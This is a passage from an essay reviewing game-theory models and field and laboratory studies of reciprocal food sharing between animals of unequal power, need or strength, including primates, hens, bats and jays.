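w > k/((1 − a)b).

With b = 1 and k = 0.4, w must exceed 0.4 if the stronger animal cannot take anything, and 0.8 if it can take half.

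### The partner with less to gain

In *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula from a model in which no player uses force. The model is about people, but they expect its results to hold for other species. They define power as the ability to give a partner more. A high-power player's gift is worth (1 + a)b, a low-power player's gift is worth (1 − a)b, and either gift reduces the giver's payoff by k.

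| | Both give | Only the high-power player gives | Only the low-power player gives | Neither gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High-power player gets** | (1 − a)b − k | −k | (1 − a)b | 0 |
| **Low-power player gets** | (1 + a)b − k | (1 + a)b | −k | 0 |

The total benefit from mutual giving is always 2b, so a changes only how the partners divide it. This kind of power is a disadvantage in the exchange because the high-power player gives the larger gift and receives the smaller one. With b = 1, k = 0.4 and a = 0.5, mutual giving earns the high-power player 0.1 per meeting and the low-power player 1.1.

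Nowak's rule for equals then applies to each player separately, with b replaced by the benefit that player receives. The high-power player's threshold is k/((1 − a)b), which is higher than the low-power player's threshold of k/((1 + a)b).

| Power difference, a | High-power player needs w above | Low-power player needs w above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
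| 0.6 | 1 (impossible) | 0.25 |

Cooperation fails when either partner has reason to stop, so its stability depends on the high-power player's threshold. When a is 0.6 or more, no number of meetings is enough, because the high-power player loses 0.4 by giving and gains at most 0.4 in return.

Inequality also makes it harder for reciprocity to begin. Colnaghi and colleagues show that a population in which nobody gives is stable for every a and w. When w is 0.9, their equations imply that players of equal power gain by reciprocating if at least about 7 per cent of their potential partners do so. At a = 0.5, low-power players gain if at least 4 per cent of high-power players reciprocate, but high-power players gain only if at least 44 per cent of low-power players do. A few reciprocating relatives could make up 7 per cent of a player's potential partners much more easily than 44 per cent.

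### When power depends on the partner

An animal may be the more powerful partner in one relationship and the less powerful in another. In a second version of the model, each animal is an equal in half of its partnerships, the superior in a quarter, and the inferior in a quarter. A strategy specifies either Tit for Tat or constant defection for each of these three situations, so there are eight strategies.

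In the gift game, playing Tit for Tat with everyone is stable at high w, and permanent defection is stable at any w. Two selective strategies are also stable under some conditions: cooperating only with equals, and cooperating only with superiors and inferiors. Colnaghi and colleagues simulated finite populations, in which chance as well as payoff determines which mutants spread. Cooperating only with equals did best in a narrow range of w, and only in populations of 500 or more, while cooperating only with unequal partners never did best. As w rose, populations mostly went straight from defecting against everyone to cooperating with everyone, so the ability to recognise power brought little advantage.

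The ability to recognise power still makes cooperation more fragile. Tit for Tat with everyone must resist a mutant that defects only against its inferiors, so it needs a w of 0.8 when a is 0.5. If no animal could recognise power, a mutant would have to defect against all its partners or none. The gifts it received from superiors and inferiors would average b, and we calculate that the threshold for w would return to k/b, or 0.4, however large a was. Similarly, in Hall and colleagues' tournaments, Grim protected sharing only against mutants that couldn't identify weaker rivals beforehand.

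Recognising power is more useful in the Snowdrift version, which models a joint task such as building a shelter. One animal can do all the work, reducing its payoff by 2k, or both can work, reducing each payoff by k. Either way, the high-power player receives a benefit of (1 − a)b and the low-power player receives (1 + a)b. When inequality is large, the stable strategy plays Tit for Tat with equals and superiors but always defects against inferiors. In finite populations it outcompetes both universal Tit for Tat and universal defection when w is low. With b = 1, k = 0.4 and a = 0.5, we calculate that it is stable for any w between 0.4 and 0.8.

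The superior leaves the work to the inferior, which resembles dominance, except that a subordinate in the Hawk-Dove game gets nothing. Here the inferior that works alone gets 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, more than the 0.5 that its idle superior gets. The arrangement also lasts only one meeting, because the inferior plays Tit for Tat. It works at the first meeting, copies its partner's defection at the second, and from then on nobody builds a shelter. A mutant that always cooperated with superiors would do better, earning 0.7 at every meeting, and could make the arrangement last, but the model has no such strategy.

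In both games, the simulated populations cooperated less as a increased, and the decline was greatest where w was high. Wang, He and colleagues (2010), in *非对称性有利于合作行为的演化* ("Asymmetry favours the evolution of cooperation"), use a Hawk-Dove model to argue the opposite. They object that the classical theories assume equally strong partners, while real partners almost never are. The disagreement may depend on what counts as cooperation. Inequality encourages the weaker animal to give way, which spares both rivals a fight, but the two animals don't share the food.

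### Why giving requires a difference in need

Inequality does not always undermine reciprocal giving, because giving benefits the partners only if the food is worth more to the receiver than to the giver. Whitlock, Davis and Yeaman, in *The costs and benefits of resource sharing* (2007), showed when this happens by plotting an animal's fitness against the amount of food it has. If the graph is a straight line, a mouthful is worth the same to both animals. If the curve flattens as an animal fills up, a well-fed animal on the flat part loses little by giving, and a hungry one on the steep part gains a lot.

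Suppose an animal's chance of surviving the week is 30 per cent with one portion of food, 70 per cent with two, 95 per cent with four and 100 per cent with five. If an animal with five portions gives one to an animal with a single portion, the giver's chance of survival falls by 5 percentage points and the receiver's rises by 40, eight times as much.

For the giver to recover its loss, the two animals must later change places. In Whitlock and colleagues' model, each is either well fed or hungry in any round. A "discriminator" gives when it is well fed and its partner is hungry, unless it remembers that the partner refused it in the previous round. Cheats never give. A population of discriminators can keep cheats out if

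k/b < s² × m × f.

Here s is the chance that an animal survives and stays in the area until the next round. It is squared because both animals must do so. m is the chance that a discriminator remembers a refusal, and f is the chance that a pair with one well-fed and one hungry animal had the opposite roles in the previous round.

The reversal term is usually the most demanding. We calculated all the figures in the table, assuming that animals are well fed half the time, that their fortunes change independently, and that s = 0.99 and m = 0.9. In the last column, partners never forget a refusal and never give again after one, instead of remembering only one round.

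| Chance that an animal's state changes between rounds | f | Benefit needed, one-round memory | Benefit needed, permanent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 113 times the cost | 1.4 times the cost |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.5 times the cost | 1.1 times the cost |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.4 times the cost | 1.04 times the cost |

In the survival example, a benefit of eight times the cost is enough if states change at random each round, but far too small if they change only one time in ten. Even in the favourable case, discriminators must make up about half the population before they do better than cheats.

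Whitlock and colleagues conclude that these conditions should be rare, and so should reciprocal food sharing between unrelated animals. They acknowledge that a longer memory would help discriminators, but the last column shows a larger effect than their discussion suggests. An animal that remembers a refusal for months can wait for its partner's luck to change. But the partners' luck must still reverse. If the same animal is always the well-fed one, a longer memory doesn't help, and if a hard winter makes both hungry at once, neither has anything to spare.

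Reputation can partly replace a reversal of fortunes between two particular animals. If any group member may refuse to feed a known cheat, only the cheat's own fortunes need to change. When states change one time in ten and a reputation lasts one round, the benefit needed falls from 113 to about 22 times the cost. Partners need no reversal at all if they trade different things, such as two foods with different nutrients, or food for some other favour, because each can always be rich in one thing and poor in the other.

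### Passing and lasting differences

Whitlock and colleagues also considered partners whose circumstances differ permanently, so that each must satisfy its own condition. Suppose one animal is well fed 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, with each animal's state random from round to round. The first gives in 48 per cent of rounds and receives in only 8 per cent. With the same survival and one-round memory as before, we calculate that the less fortunate animal gains by reciprocating if a gift's benefit is at least 2.4 times its cost, while the more fortunate one needs a benefit of at least 14 times the cost. In the survival example, the more fortunate animal would therefore stop giving, as the high-power player does in Colnaghi and colleagues' model.

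They predict that reciprocity is also unlikely between animals with different reproductive value, meaning the number of descendants each can still expect to leave. Their equations support this less clearly. If one animal's fitness curve is 30 per cent as high as the other's at every point, its costs and benefits both shrink to 30 per cent, so its k/b stays the same. A difference in reproductive value makes reciprocity harder only if the animals also differ in survival, in the shape of their fitness curves, or in how often they are in need.

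Giving to relatives avoids these difficulties because the receiver never has to give anything back. By Hamilton's rule, selection favors a gift that adds eight times as much to the receiver's fitness as it takes from the giver's whenever their relatedness exceeds one eighth. An old animal that can no longer breed may therefore feed its young relatives for the rest of its life, although the same lasting difference between strangers would prevent an exchange.

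The two papers therefore conflict less than their main conclusions suggest. When partners differ in need, a gift is worth more to the receiver than to the giver, which supports reciprocity if each partner can expect to be the needy one in turn. But if a difference in strength or prospects never reverses, one partner has too little to gain from reciprocating.

We can check this by letting power change hands within a pair in Colnaghi and colleagues' gift game. We again set a = 0.5 and assume that partners never give after a refusal. If the same partner always has the power, w must exceed 0.8 for giving to be stable. If power changes hands at one meeting in ten, we calculate that a w of about 0.58 is enough, because the partner that receives the smaller gifts now can expect larger ones later. If power is random at each meeting, the threshold is 0.4, the same as for equals. Such temporary differences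 in power neither harm nor help giving in this game, because the giver loses k whether or not it has the power, whereas a temporary difference in hunger reduces what the giver loses.

### Unequal contributions

Cooperation can survive a lasting difference between partners if they can give different amounts. If a = 0.5 and the high-power player gives only 58 per cent of its full gift, at 58 per cent of the cost, we calculate that both players have a threshold of 0.46, well below 0.8. Cooperation is easiest to sustain when the cost of giving, as a fraction of what the giver receives, is the same for both partners.

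*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies unequal contributions in a repeated public goods game. Each round, every player receives an endowment and chooses how much to put in a common pot. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and divides the result equally among the players. In a two-player game, a player with productivity 1.9 gets back 0.95 of each token it contributes, so it loses 0.05 per token and its partner gains 0.95. With productivity 1.3, it loses 0.35 per token and its partner gains 0.65.

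They proved that full cooperation is possible only if Grim can sustain it. With two players, this requires, for each of them,

w ≥ (2 − own productivity) × own endowment / (partner's productivity × partner's endowment).

Too much inequality always rules out cooperation, because a player with nearly all the tokens has little to gain from its partner. But when the players differ in productivity, some unequal splits support cooperation better than an equal one. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation is possible at the lowest w when the more productive player has about 69 per cent of the tokens. The more productive player should also contribute more, whereas the high-power player in the gift game should give less. The same rule about costs and receipts explains both results, because the productive player recovers most of what it contributes and the high-power player recovers nothing.

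Hauser and colleagues tested this with 436 people recruited online, who played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. For each of the five treatments, the table shows the threshold, which we calculated from the formula, and the share of rounds in which both players contributed everything.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest w for cooperation | Both contributed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
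| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 58% |
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 57% |
| Unequal productivity | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 51% |
| Unequal endowment | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | impossible | 16% |

The observed order matches the order of the thresholds. But the thresholds alone don't explain the large drop between the third and fourth treatments, since a pair that expects at least 20 rounds easily meets a threshold of w = 0.75. Mistakes may explain the drop. In Hauser and colleagues' evolutionary simulations, players sometimes made the wrong move, which ends cooperation under Grim, and cooperation evolved where Pavlov was stable. We calculate that in very long games Pavlov is stable only if the figure in the fourth column is at most one half, and only the first three treatments meet that condition.

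Aligned inequality also produced the largest surplus of any treatment. Most players with 75 tokens matched the *proportion* their partners contributed, even though this meant contributing three times as many tokens. Under misaligned inequality, the richer players often matched only the *number* of tokens. Partners who disagree about what counts as an equal contribution can each believe the other is cheating, and the equations don't account for this obstacle.

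### Other experiments with unequal people

Most of the experiments that Colnaghi and colleagues review found less cooperation in unequal Prisoner's Dilemmas than in equal ones. Players with less to gain from cooperation were more tempted to defect, as the model predicts. Those with more to gain were more likely to start cooperating and less likely to retaliate when their partner defected. Showing people the payoffs increased cooperation in equal games but reduced it in unequal ones, which suggests that some players defected because they could see that the exchange favoured their partner. Natural selection acting on payoffs alone would not produce that reaction, so these results support the model's prediction more than its mechanism.

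Other experiments varied the power to punish. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) had strong and weak players play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could also punish each other. A player who had defected was most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing the defector as well brought no further benefit, and in some circumstances it made the defector more likely to defect again and retaliate.

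Unequal power to punish has sometimes increased cooperation. In a later experiment by the same group, which Colnaghi and colleagues describe, it did so when players could choose how much to contribute, but it did not in another experiment where they could only cooperate or defect. Unequal power also worked better when the stronger player used it to encourage joint cooperation rather than to exploit its partner. A strong player can use punishment to keep a weak one contributing. In the gift game, however, the strong player is the first to lose its reason to give, and a weak partner's punishment may do too little harm to give it a new one.

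## Do real animals share under the predicted conditions?

The models make predictions about which animals should share, but most field and laboratory studies measured something slightly different.

| Prediction | What the studies discussed below measured |
|---|---|
| Evenly matched animals share more than unequal ones | Which animals usually win conflicts, rather than who would win a fight |
| Dangerous fights lead to dominance | None measured both the harm from fighting and how animals divided food |
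| Fights are common at first and then fade | Aggression in hens as they grew up, and towards newcomers |
| Aggression depends on the number of competitors and clumps of food | Aggression in flocks of different sizes, but not with different numbers of clumps |
| An animal stops sharing with a partner that stops first | Blue jays' cooperation in an artificial Prisoner's Dilemma; in bats and apes, only whether giving and receiving went together |

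### Tolerant and despotic apes

Primatologists call a group despotic if higher-ranking animals win nearly every conflict, and egalitarian if the results are more even. They measure this by the steepness of the dominance hierarchy. Each animal gets a score based on its wins and losses, and steepness is the average change in score from one rank to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. We calculate that the steepness would be 2p − 1 if the higher-ranking animal had the same chance p of winning in every pair.

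Jaeggi, Stevens and van Schaik (2010), in *Tolerant Food Sharing and Reciprocity Is Precluded by Despotism Among Bonobos*, compared 11 adult chimpanzees in a Swiss zoo with 6 adult bonobos in a Belgian one. They put out paper bags of vegetables, which one ape could carry off and defend, and recorded what happened when others approached the owner.

| | Chimpanzees | Bonobos |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness of the hierarchy | 0.18 | 0.54 |
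| Transfers per hour of holding food | 21.4 | 2.6 |
| Approaches that obtained food | 33% | 19% |
| Transfers the owner tolerated (average per owner) | 72% | 36% |

By the formula above, the higher-ranking animal would win about 59 per cent of conflicts in the chimpanzee group and 77 per cent in the bonobo group. If a fight lowers the winner's payoff by 0.1 and the loser's by between 0.2 and 0.6, PD Tit for Tat leads to sharing at 59 per cent but not at 77 per cent.

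The chimpanzees also gave food mainly to those that gave to them. By our conversion of the published estimates, an animal's odds of getting food from an owner were about 4.6 times higher if the owner's own approaches to that animal had always succeeded than if they had always failed. Among the bonobos, the relationship between giving and receiving was negative, and most food went from subordinates to dominants.

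This is weak evidence for the prediction about similar rivals. Each species was represented by a single group, and steepness counts every conflict that an animal wins, including those in which its opponent flees, so it is not a measure of fighting ability. In Hall and colleagues' model, an animal that is only slightly weaker always yields when fights are dangerous, so a group of near equals could have a steepness of 1. A steep hierarchy may therefore result from dominance relationships rather than large differences in strength.

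Jaeggi and colleagues also looked at individual pairs, but they tested whether owners were more tolerant of animals that usually beat them, not of equals. Among chimpanzees, owners tended to tolerate stronger animals more, although the effect was statistically uncertain. An owner that gives way to a stronger rival may simply be avoiding conflict.

The difference between bonobos and chimpanzees disappeared in a larger sample. In *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees*, Van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues (2023) tested 225 apes in 16 zoo and sanctuary groups. They spread peanuts or cooked pasta over a strip scaled to group size and counted how many animals fed there together. On average, 34 per cent of the group did so in both species. Groups of the same species differed considerably, sometimes even at the same site.

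This result undermines the contrast between tolerant chimpanzees and despotic bonobos, but it doesn't rule out a link between despotism and sharing. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested group size, relatedness, age and sex ratio as possible explanations, but not the steepness of the dominance hierarchy. Scattered pasta is also harder for one animal to keep for itself than a bag of vegetables, so a strong ape gains less by attacking.

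In *Drivers of Dyadic Cofeeding Tolerance in Pan*, Staes, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) used the pasta test to study pairs among 21 bonobos and 22 chimpanzees. Pairs that groomed and supported each other more fed together more tolerantly, and pairs with more mutual aggression fed together less peacefully. Kinship also predicted tolerance, but species did not. Close partners probably meet more often and have more to lose from a quarrel, as stable sharing in the repeated game requires. But tolerant feeding could also make them close, and the study did not compare the two animals' fighting abilities.

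### Does a steep hierarchy prevent sharing?

Macaques allow a wider comparison because primatologists sort the species into four grades, from most despotic to most egalitarian. Bhattacharjee, Zijlstra and colleagues (2026), in *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies*, studied 13 captive groups of six species and ran a similar feeding test on 105 animals in 11 of the groups. The more despotic groups tended to feed together more tolerantly, the opposite of what one would expect from their grades.

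The grades were only a rough guide to steepness in these groups. Among adult females, groups in more egalitarian grades had shallower hierarchies (a correlation of −0.61). With males included, the correlation was only −0.33, and its credible interval included zero. The feeding test included both sexes and juveniles.

In another experiment, two monkeys had to pull opposite ends of a string at the same time to bring food within reach. In the most despotic grade, 32 per cent of the possible pairs succeeded at least once, compared with 89 per cent in the most egalitarian. Yet the despotic groups, whose monkeys were selective about their partners, had the higher overall success rate because a few of their pairs cooperated very often.

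Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether a difference in rank made a pair less likely to cooperate, and found no clear effect in 214 pairs. This test comes closer to showing whether similar animals get along better than the group comparisons do. But the food trays were too far apart for one monkey to use both at once, so the task mainly measured willingness to work together rather than how rivals divide food that either could take.

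In computer simulations of grooming, steep hierarchies mostly restricted strong bonds to animals of similar rank. If the same pattern occurs in real macaques, it could reflect kinship instead of similar strength, since close relatives often hold neighbouring ranks.

Huang, Arlet and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates*, found that the steepness of a group's hierarchy did not predict how strongly the benefits its members got depended on rank. They used 153 results on feeding success, mating success, fertility and infant survival from 64 groups of 27 kinds of primate, and the finding held for all four methods of calculating steepness. If steepness measured how much the strong can take from the weak, high rank should have brought larger benefits in steeper hierarchies.

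Huang and colleagues suggest that subordinates compensate in other ways, such as feeding elsewhere or forming alliances. A hierarchy can therefore be steep without making the division of food very unequal. The pair model leaves out alliances and other feeding sites, so a subordinate that yields gets nothing. Huang and colleagues' analysis combined several kinds of benefit and drew heavily on macaques, so it provides little evidence about how any two animals divide a particular item.

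### Hens that fight first and settle later

The prediction that early fights fade has better support, although the evidence concerns dominance more than sharing. Hens form a pecking order, and Dijkman reports that when new hens join an established flock, the residents fight them violently but show little aggression towards one another. The successful learners in Hall and colleagues' tournaments would do the same, since they attack unfamiliar rivals and stop once they know the likely result.

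Settled relationships also depend on what the birds look like. In *The looks matter; aggression escalation from changes on phenotypic appearance*, adult hens lived in flocks of 10, 20 or 40 in which all the birds initially looked alike. Aggression was low at first in flocks of every size, but rose substantially when the experimenters changed the appearance of 30 per cent of the birds. The hens could still fight, so the earlier peace must have depended on something about familiar flockmates. The hens may no longer have recognised the altered birds and had to settle their relationships again. Alternatively, hens may attack any bird that looks unusual, which would require no memory of past fights.

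Fighting to establish dominance is worthwhile only if the winner can benefit from it later. Pagel and Dawkins (1997) modelled this in *Peck Orders and Group-Size in Laying Hens* and concluded that the same two birds must be likely to meet repeatedly for their early fights to be worthwhile.

Hall and colleagues' payoffs imply that a stronger hen needs more contests to gain from fighting in a larger flock. Suppose she wins 70 per cent of fights and needs five fights to make a rival yield. Each fight takes 0.1 of an item from the winner's payoff and 1.2 from the loser's. On average, each of the five fights leaves her 0.23 of an item worse off than sharing, and each later meeting leaves her half an item better off. She breaks even after about seven meetings with the same rival, including the five fights. If she meets her flockmates equally often, that takes about 66 contests in a flock of 10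 and about 870 in a flock of 120.

Experiments with large flocks support this reasoning. *Social discrimination and aggression by laying hens in large groups* compared hens from flocks of 10 and 120 by showing them familiar and unfamiliar birds in cages. Hens from small flocks were more aggressive to strangers than to flockmates. Birds in the large flocks rarely tried to fight.

*Decreasing aggressions with increasing group size in young domestic fowl* followed young hens from 3 to 18 weeks of age in groups of 15, 30, 60 and 120. Aggressive pecking peaked during this period in groups of every size. Larger groups were less aggressive, and crowding doesn't explain this because every group had the same floor space per bird. The peak fits a period of early fighting followed by settled relationships, although aggression might also have fallen just because the birds were getting older.

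These findings seem to contradict the Forager's Dilemma, the group model in which retaliation maintains sharing best when there are few competitors, but birds in large flocks may peck less because dominance over one of 119 companions isn't worth fighting for, not because they deter one another from attacking. Dubois and colleagues' model without repeated partners also predicts a smaller proportion of Hawks in larger groups. The hen studies can't test what the Forager's Dilemma predicts about the number or richness of food clumps, because they varied flock size or appearance instead.

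### Other reasons to give up food

If evenly matched animals do share more, fear of retaliation may not be the reason. In *Food-Sharing Models*, Jaeggi and Gurven (2018) begin with the Hawk-Dove game and agree that large differences in fighting ability should prevent sharing, but they explain most transfers by a difference in need between the animal that has the food and the one that arrives later.

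They illustrate it with the meat of a peccary, a piglike animal that Ache hunters in Paraguay bring home. They assume that each additional kilogram is worth less than the last. An owner of the whole animal who gives up 1 kg then loses the equivalent of 102 kilocalories, while someone with no meat who receives it gains 6,172. Even an owner with only 6 kg left loses just 1,378 by giving up one. Someone with no meat therefore has far more reason to fight for it than the owner has to defend it.

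Under this explanation, called tolerated theft or tolerated scrounging, the owner plays Dove because the newcomer is prepared to play Hawk. Two animals that both play Dove could look the same, eating from one carcass with no sign of aggression, but a tolerated thief would fight if the owner refused, and the owner would not fight back. Tolerated theft explains why animals and people share large items most, but Jaeggi and Gurven note that it can't explain why they prefer some recipients to others.

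Harassment works in a similar way. A beggar that pulls at the food or gets in the way leaves the owner less time to eat, so the owner may lose less by giving up some of the food than by keeping it all. Stevens and Stephens modeled this mathematically in 2002. Jaeggi and colleagues cite field studies in which food transfers became more frequent as harassment increased in some groups of chimpanzees and bonobos. In their own experiments, owners never approached others to offer food, with one exception, and an ape that only watched an owner eat never received any. Almost all food changed hands because another ape begged for it or took it.

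But harassment and reciprocity can act together. If an owner has to give something to one of several beggars, it can choose the one that fed it last week. The chimpanzees appear to have had this choice. The bonobos had less choice, since a rival took the food despite the owner's resistance in 57.5 per cent of their transfers.

Kinship also leads animals to give up food. In the chimpanzee group, 3 of the 55 pairs of adults were maternal relatives, but these pairs accounted for nearly 10 per cent of transfers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues let macaques deliver food to others in their group and found that the odds of delivery were about three times as high between relatives (by our conversion of their estimate). Whitlock and colleagues cite a review of mammals that nurse other mothers' young, which found no conclusive support for reciprocity and concluded that kinship, mistakes or immediate mutual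 benefit could explain every case.

In mutual benefit, both animals gain at once, so neither has to trust the other to repay it later. The macaques' string task is an example, because a monkey that let go would also lose its own food. Hunting together can work the same way if each hunter gets more than it would alone. But as Jaeggi and Gurven point out, mutual benefit explains why animals obtain food together and doesn't explain why an animal that already holds food gives some away.

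Even an animal strong enough to gain more by fighting may also have a reason to share if weaker partners can withdraw their help or leave. Jaeggi and Van Schaik (2011), in *The evolution of food sharing in primates*, proposed that owners share food with group members whose help they need in other ways and who could help someone else instead. *Cofeeding at rich clumped food patches in free-ranging dogs* describes a similar idea, in which a high-ranking dog that keeps all the food might lose collaborators or drive them out of the group.

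More than one of these explanations can be true. Jaeggi and Gurven's meta-analysis of 25 studies of human foragers and other primates found that tolerated theft, kinship and reciprocity had independent effects of similar size on food sharing. This is the broadest support for reciprocal food sharing among primates, but it is based largely on who gave to whom, which can't show what an animal would do if its partner stopped giving.

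### Is reciprocity rare?

Researchers have long disputed that last point. In the early 2000s, Hammerstein's *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?* argued that three decades of research had found only a modest number of examples of reciprocity in animals, far fewer than the theory seemed to predict. He thought the problem was the repeated game itself.

In the repeated game, the same two players stay together, but most animals can leave. If an attacker can take food from one sharing partner and then move to another, no one retaliates, however long the animals live. Even when two animals meet many times, they may be choosing to stay together because new partners are hard to find.

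The black hamlet, a coral reef fish, produces both eggs and sperm, and eggs are scarcer. Mating partners take turns releasing small parcels of eggs for the other to fertilise. This looks like Tit for Tat, but Hammerstein and Friedman found a simpler explanation. A fish does better to stay while its partner still has eggs, because if it left after fertilising one parcel, it would gain little and would have to find another partner before spawning ended that evening.

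Hammerstein also argued that animals have difficulty connecting an act with a reward that comes much later. His example is blue jays, which failed to learn lasting cooperation when the reward for defecting came immediately and the reward for cooperating came slightly later. In the later experiment described above, jays cooperated with a Tit for Tat partner once their food accumulated before they could eat it. This result is the most direct evidence here that retaliation can maintain cooperation in an animal. But the apparatus set the payoffs, and the birds never fought, so the experiment doesn't show that wild jays face a Prisoner's Dilemma over food.

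The best-known field example is the vampire bat, which starves after about two nights without blood. In Wilkinson's 1984 experiment with unrelated females, a hungry bat was more likely to get blood from a bat it had fed before.

Hammerstein objected that Wilkinson did not test whether a bat that had been refused would later refuse in turn. Bats might prefer certain companions for other reasons, such as smell, and feed them regardless of how they had behaved. In nature, roost-mates are often relatives, so a rule of feeding familiar companions could have evolved through kinship and still operate among unrelated bats in an experiment. Whitlock and colleagues accept reciprocity in vampire bats and chimpanzees but attribute part of the sharing in both to kinship.

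Hammerstein found reciprocity more convincing where animals exchange small favours quickly. Impala, for example, take short turns grooming each other's heads and necks, which they can't reach themselves, so if one stops, the other has lost very little. Whitlock and colleagues found many reports of reciprocal grooming and alliances but very few of reciprocal food sharing, as their model predicts.

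Others think the standard of proof is too strict. Jaeggi and Gurven argue that animals can reciprocate without keeping close track of favours. They need only recognise individuals, come to like those that benefit them, and spend time with them. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* refers to evidence of reciprocal exchange in more than 160 species. That total covers many kinds of help besides food, and includes animals that respond to being helped by helping any individual, not just the one that helped them, so it is compatible with Hammerstein's view that Tit for Tat-like sharing is rare.

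The chimpanzees illustrate what divides the two sides. Over several months, their giving and receiving balanced, but Jaeggi and colleagues found no sign that an ape gave more within hours of receiving. For a strict test of Tit for Tat, this is a failure. It is not necessarily a failure for the theory, because a slower response can also deter cheats. Suppose an animal keeps giving to a partner until it has given n times without any return, and then stops for good. We calculate that permanent cheating is unprofitable if

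wⁿ ≥ k/b.

With n = 1, this is the usual rule for Tit for Tat. If the receiver gains three times what the giver loses and the chance of meeting again is 0.9, an animal can give up to ten times without return and still deter a permanent cheat. A bond that slowly weakens when favours stop could therefore deter such cheats as Tit for Tat does, but a partner could exploit it by giving just often enough to maintain the bond.

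Some sharing doesn't fit even this looser definition of reciprocity. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* finds little support for reciprocity in bonobos, and describes a wild male that caught an antelope and let females from both his own group and a neighbouring one have some of the meat. Such sharing may help to form new relationships, but it does not depend on an existing one.

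### Measuring the cost of a fight

None of the food-sharing studies above measured both the cost of fighting and relative strength for the same pair of animals. They therefore don't test the prediction that dangerous fights lead to dominance, or Hall and colleagues' more specific claim that sharing requires both low fighting costs and rivals of similar strength. Biologists can count wounds, but comparing the harm they cause with the value of a meal is harder.

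An experimenter could avoid part of this difficulty by changing the amount of food, because C is the harm from a fight relative to what the winner gains. If the stronger animal in a pair wins 65 per cent of fights, and a fight does the same harm whatever the size of the meal, we calculate that the pair should behave as follows under PD Tit for Tat.

| Food at stake | Winner's cost | Loser's cost | Predicted outcome |
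|---|---|---|---|
| Two portions | 0.05 | 0.2 | Fighting at every meeting after the first |
| One portion | 0.1 | 0.4 | Sharing |
| Two thirds of a portion | 0.15 | 0.6 | Dominance |

Here the animals share only the middle amount. With more food, the stronger animal prefers to fight, and with less, the weaker one does better to yield. Tolerated theft instead predicts that a larger item is always easier to share, because its owner needs the last part of it less. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would have to place the food where neither animal owned it, let the same pair meet many times at each amount, and check that two portions were worth about twice as much to them as one.
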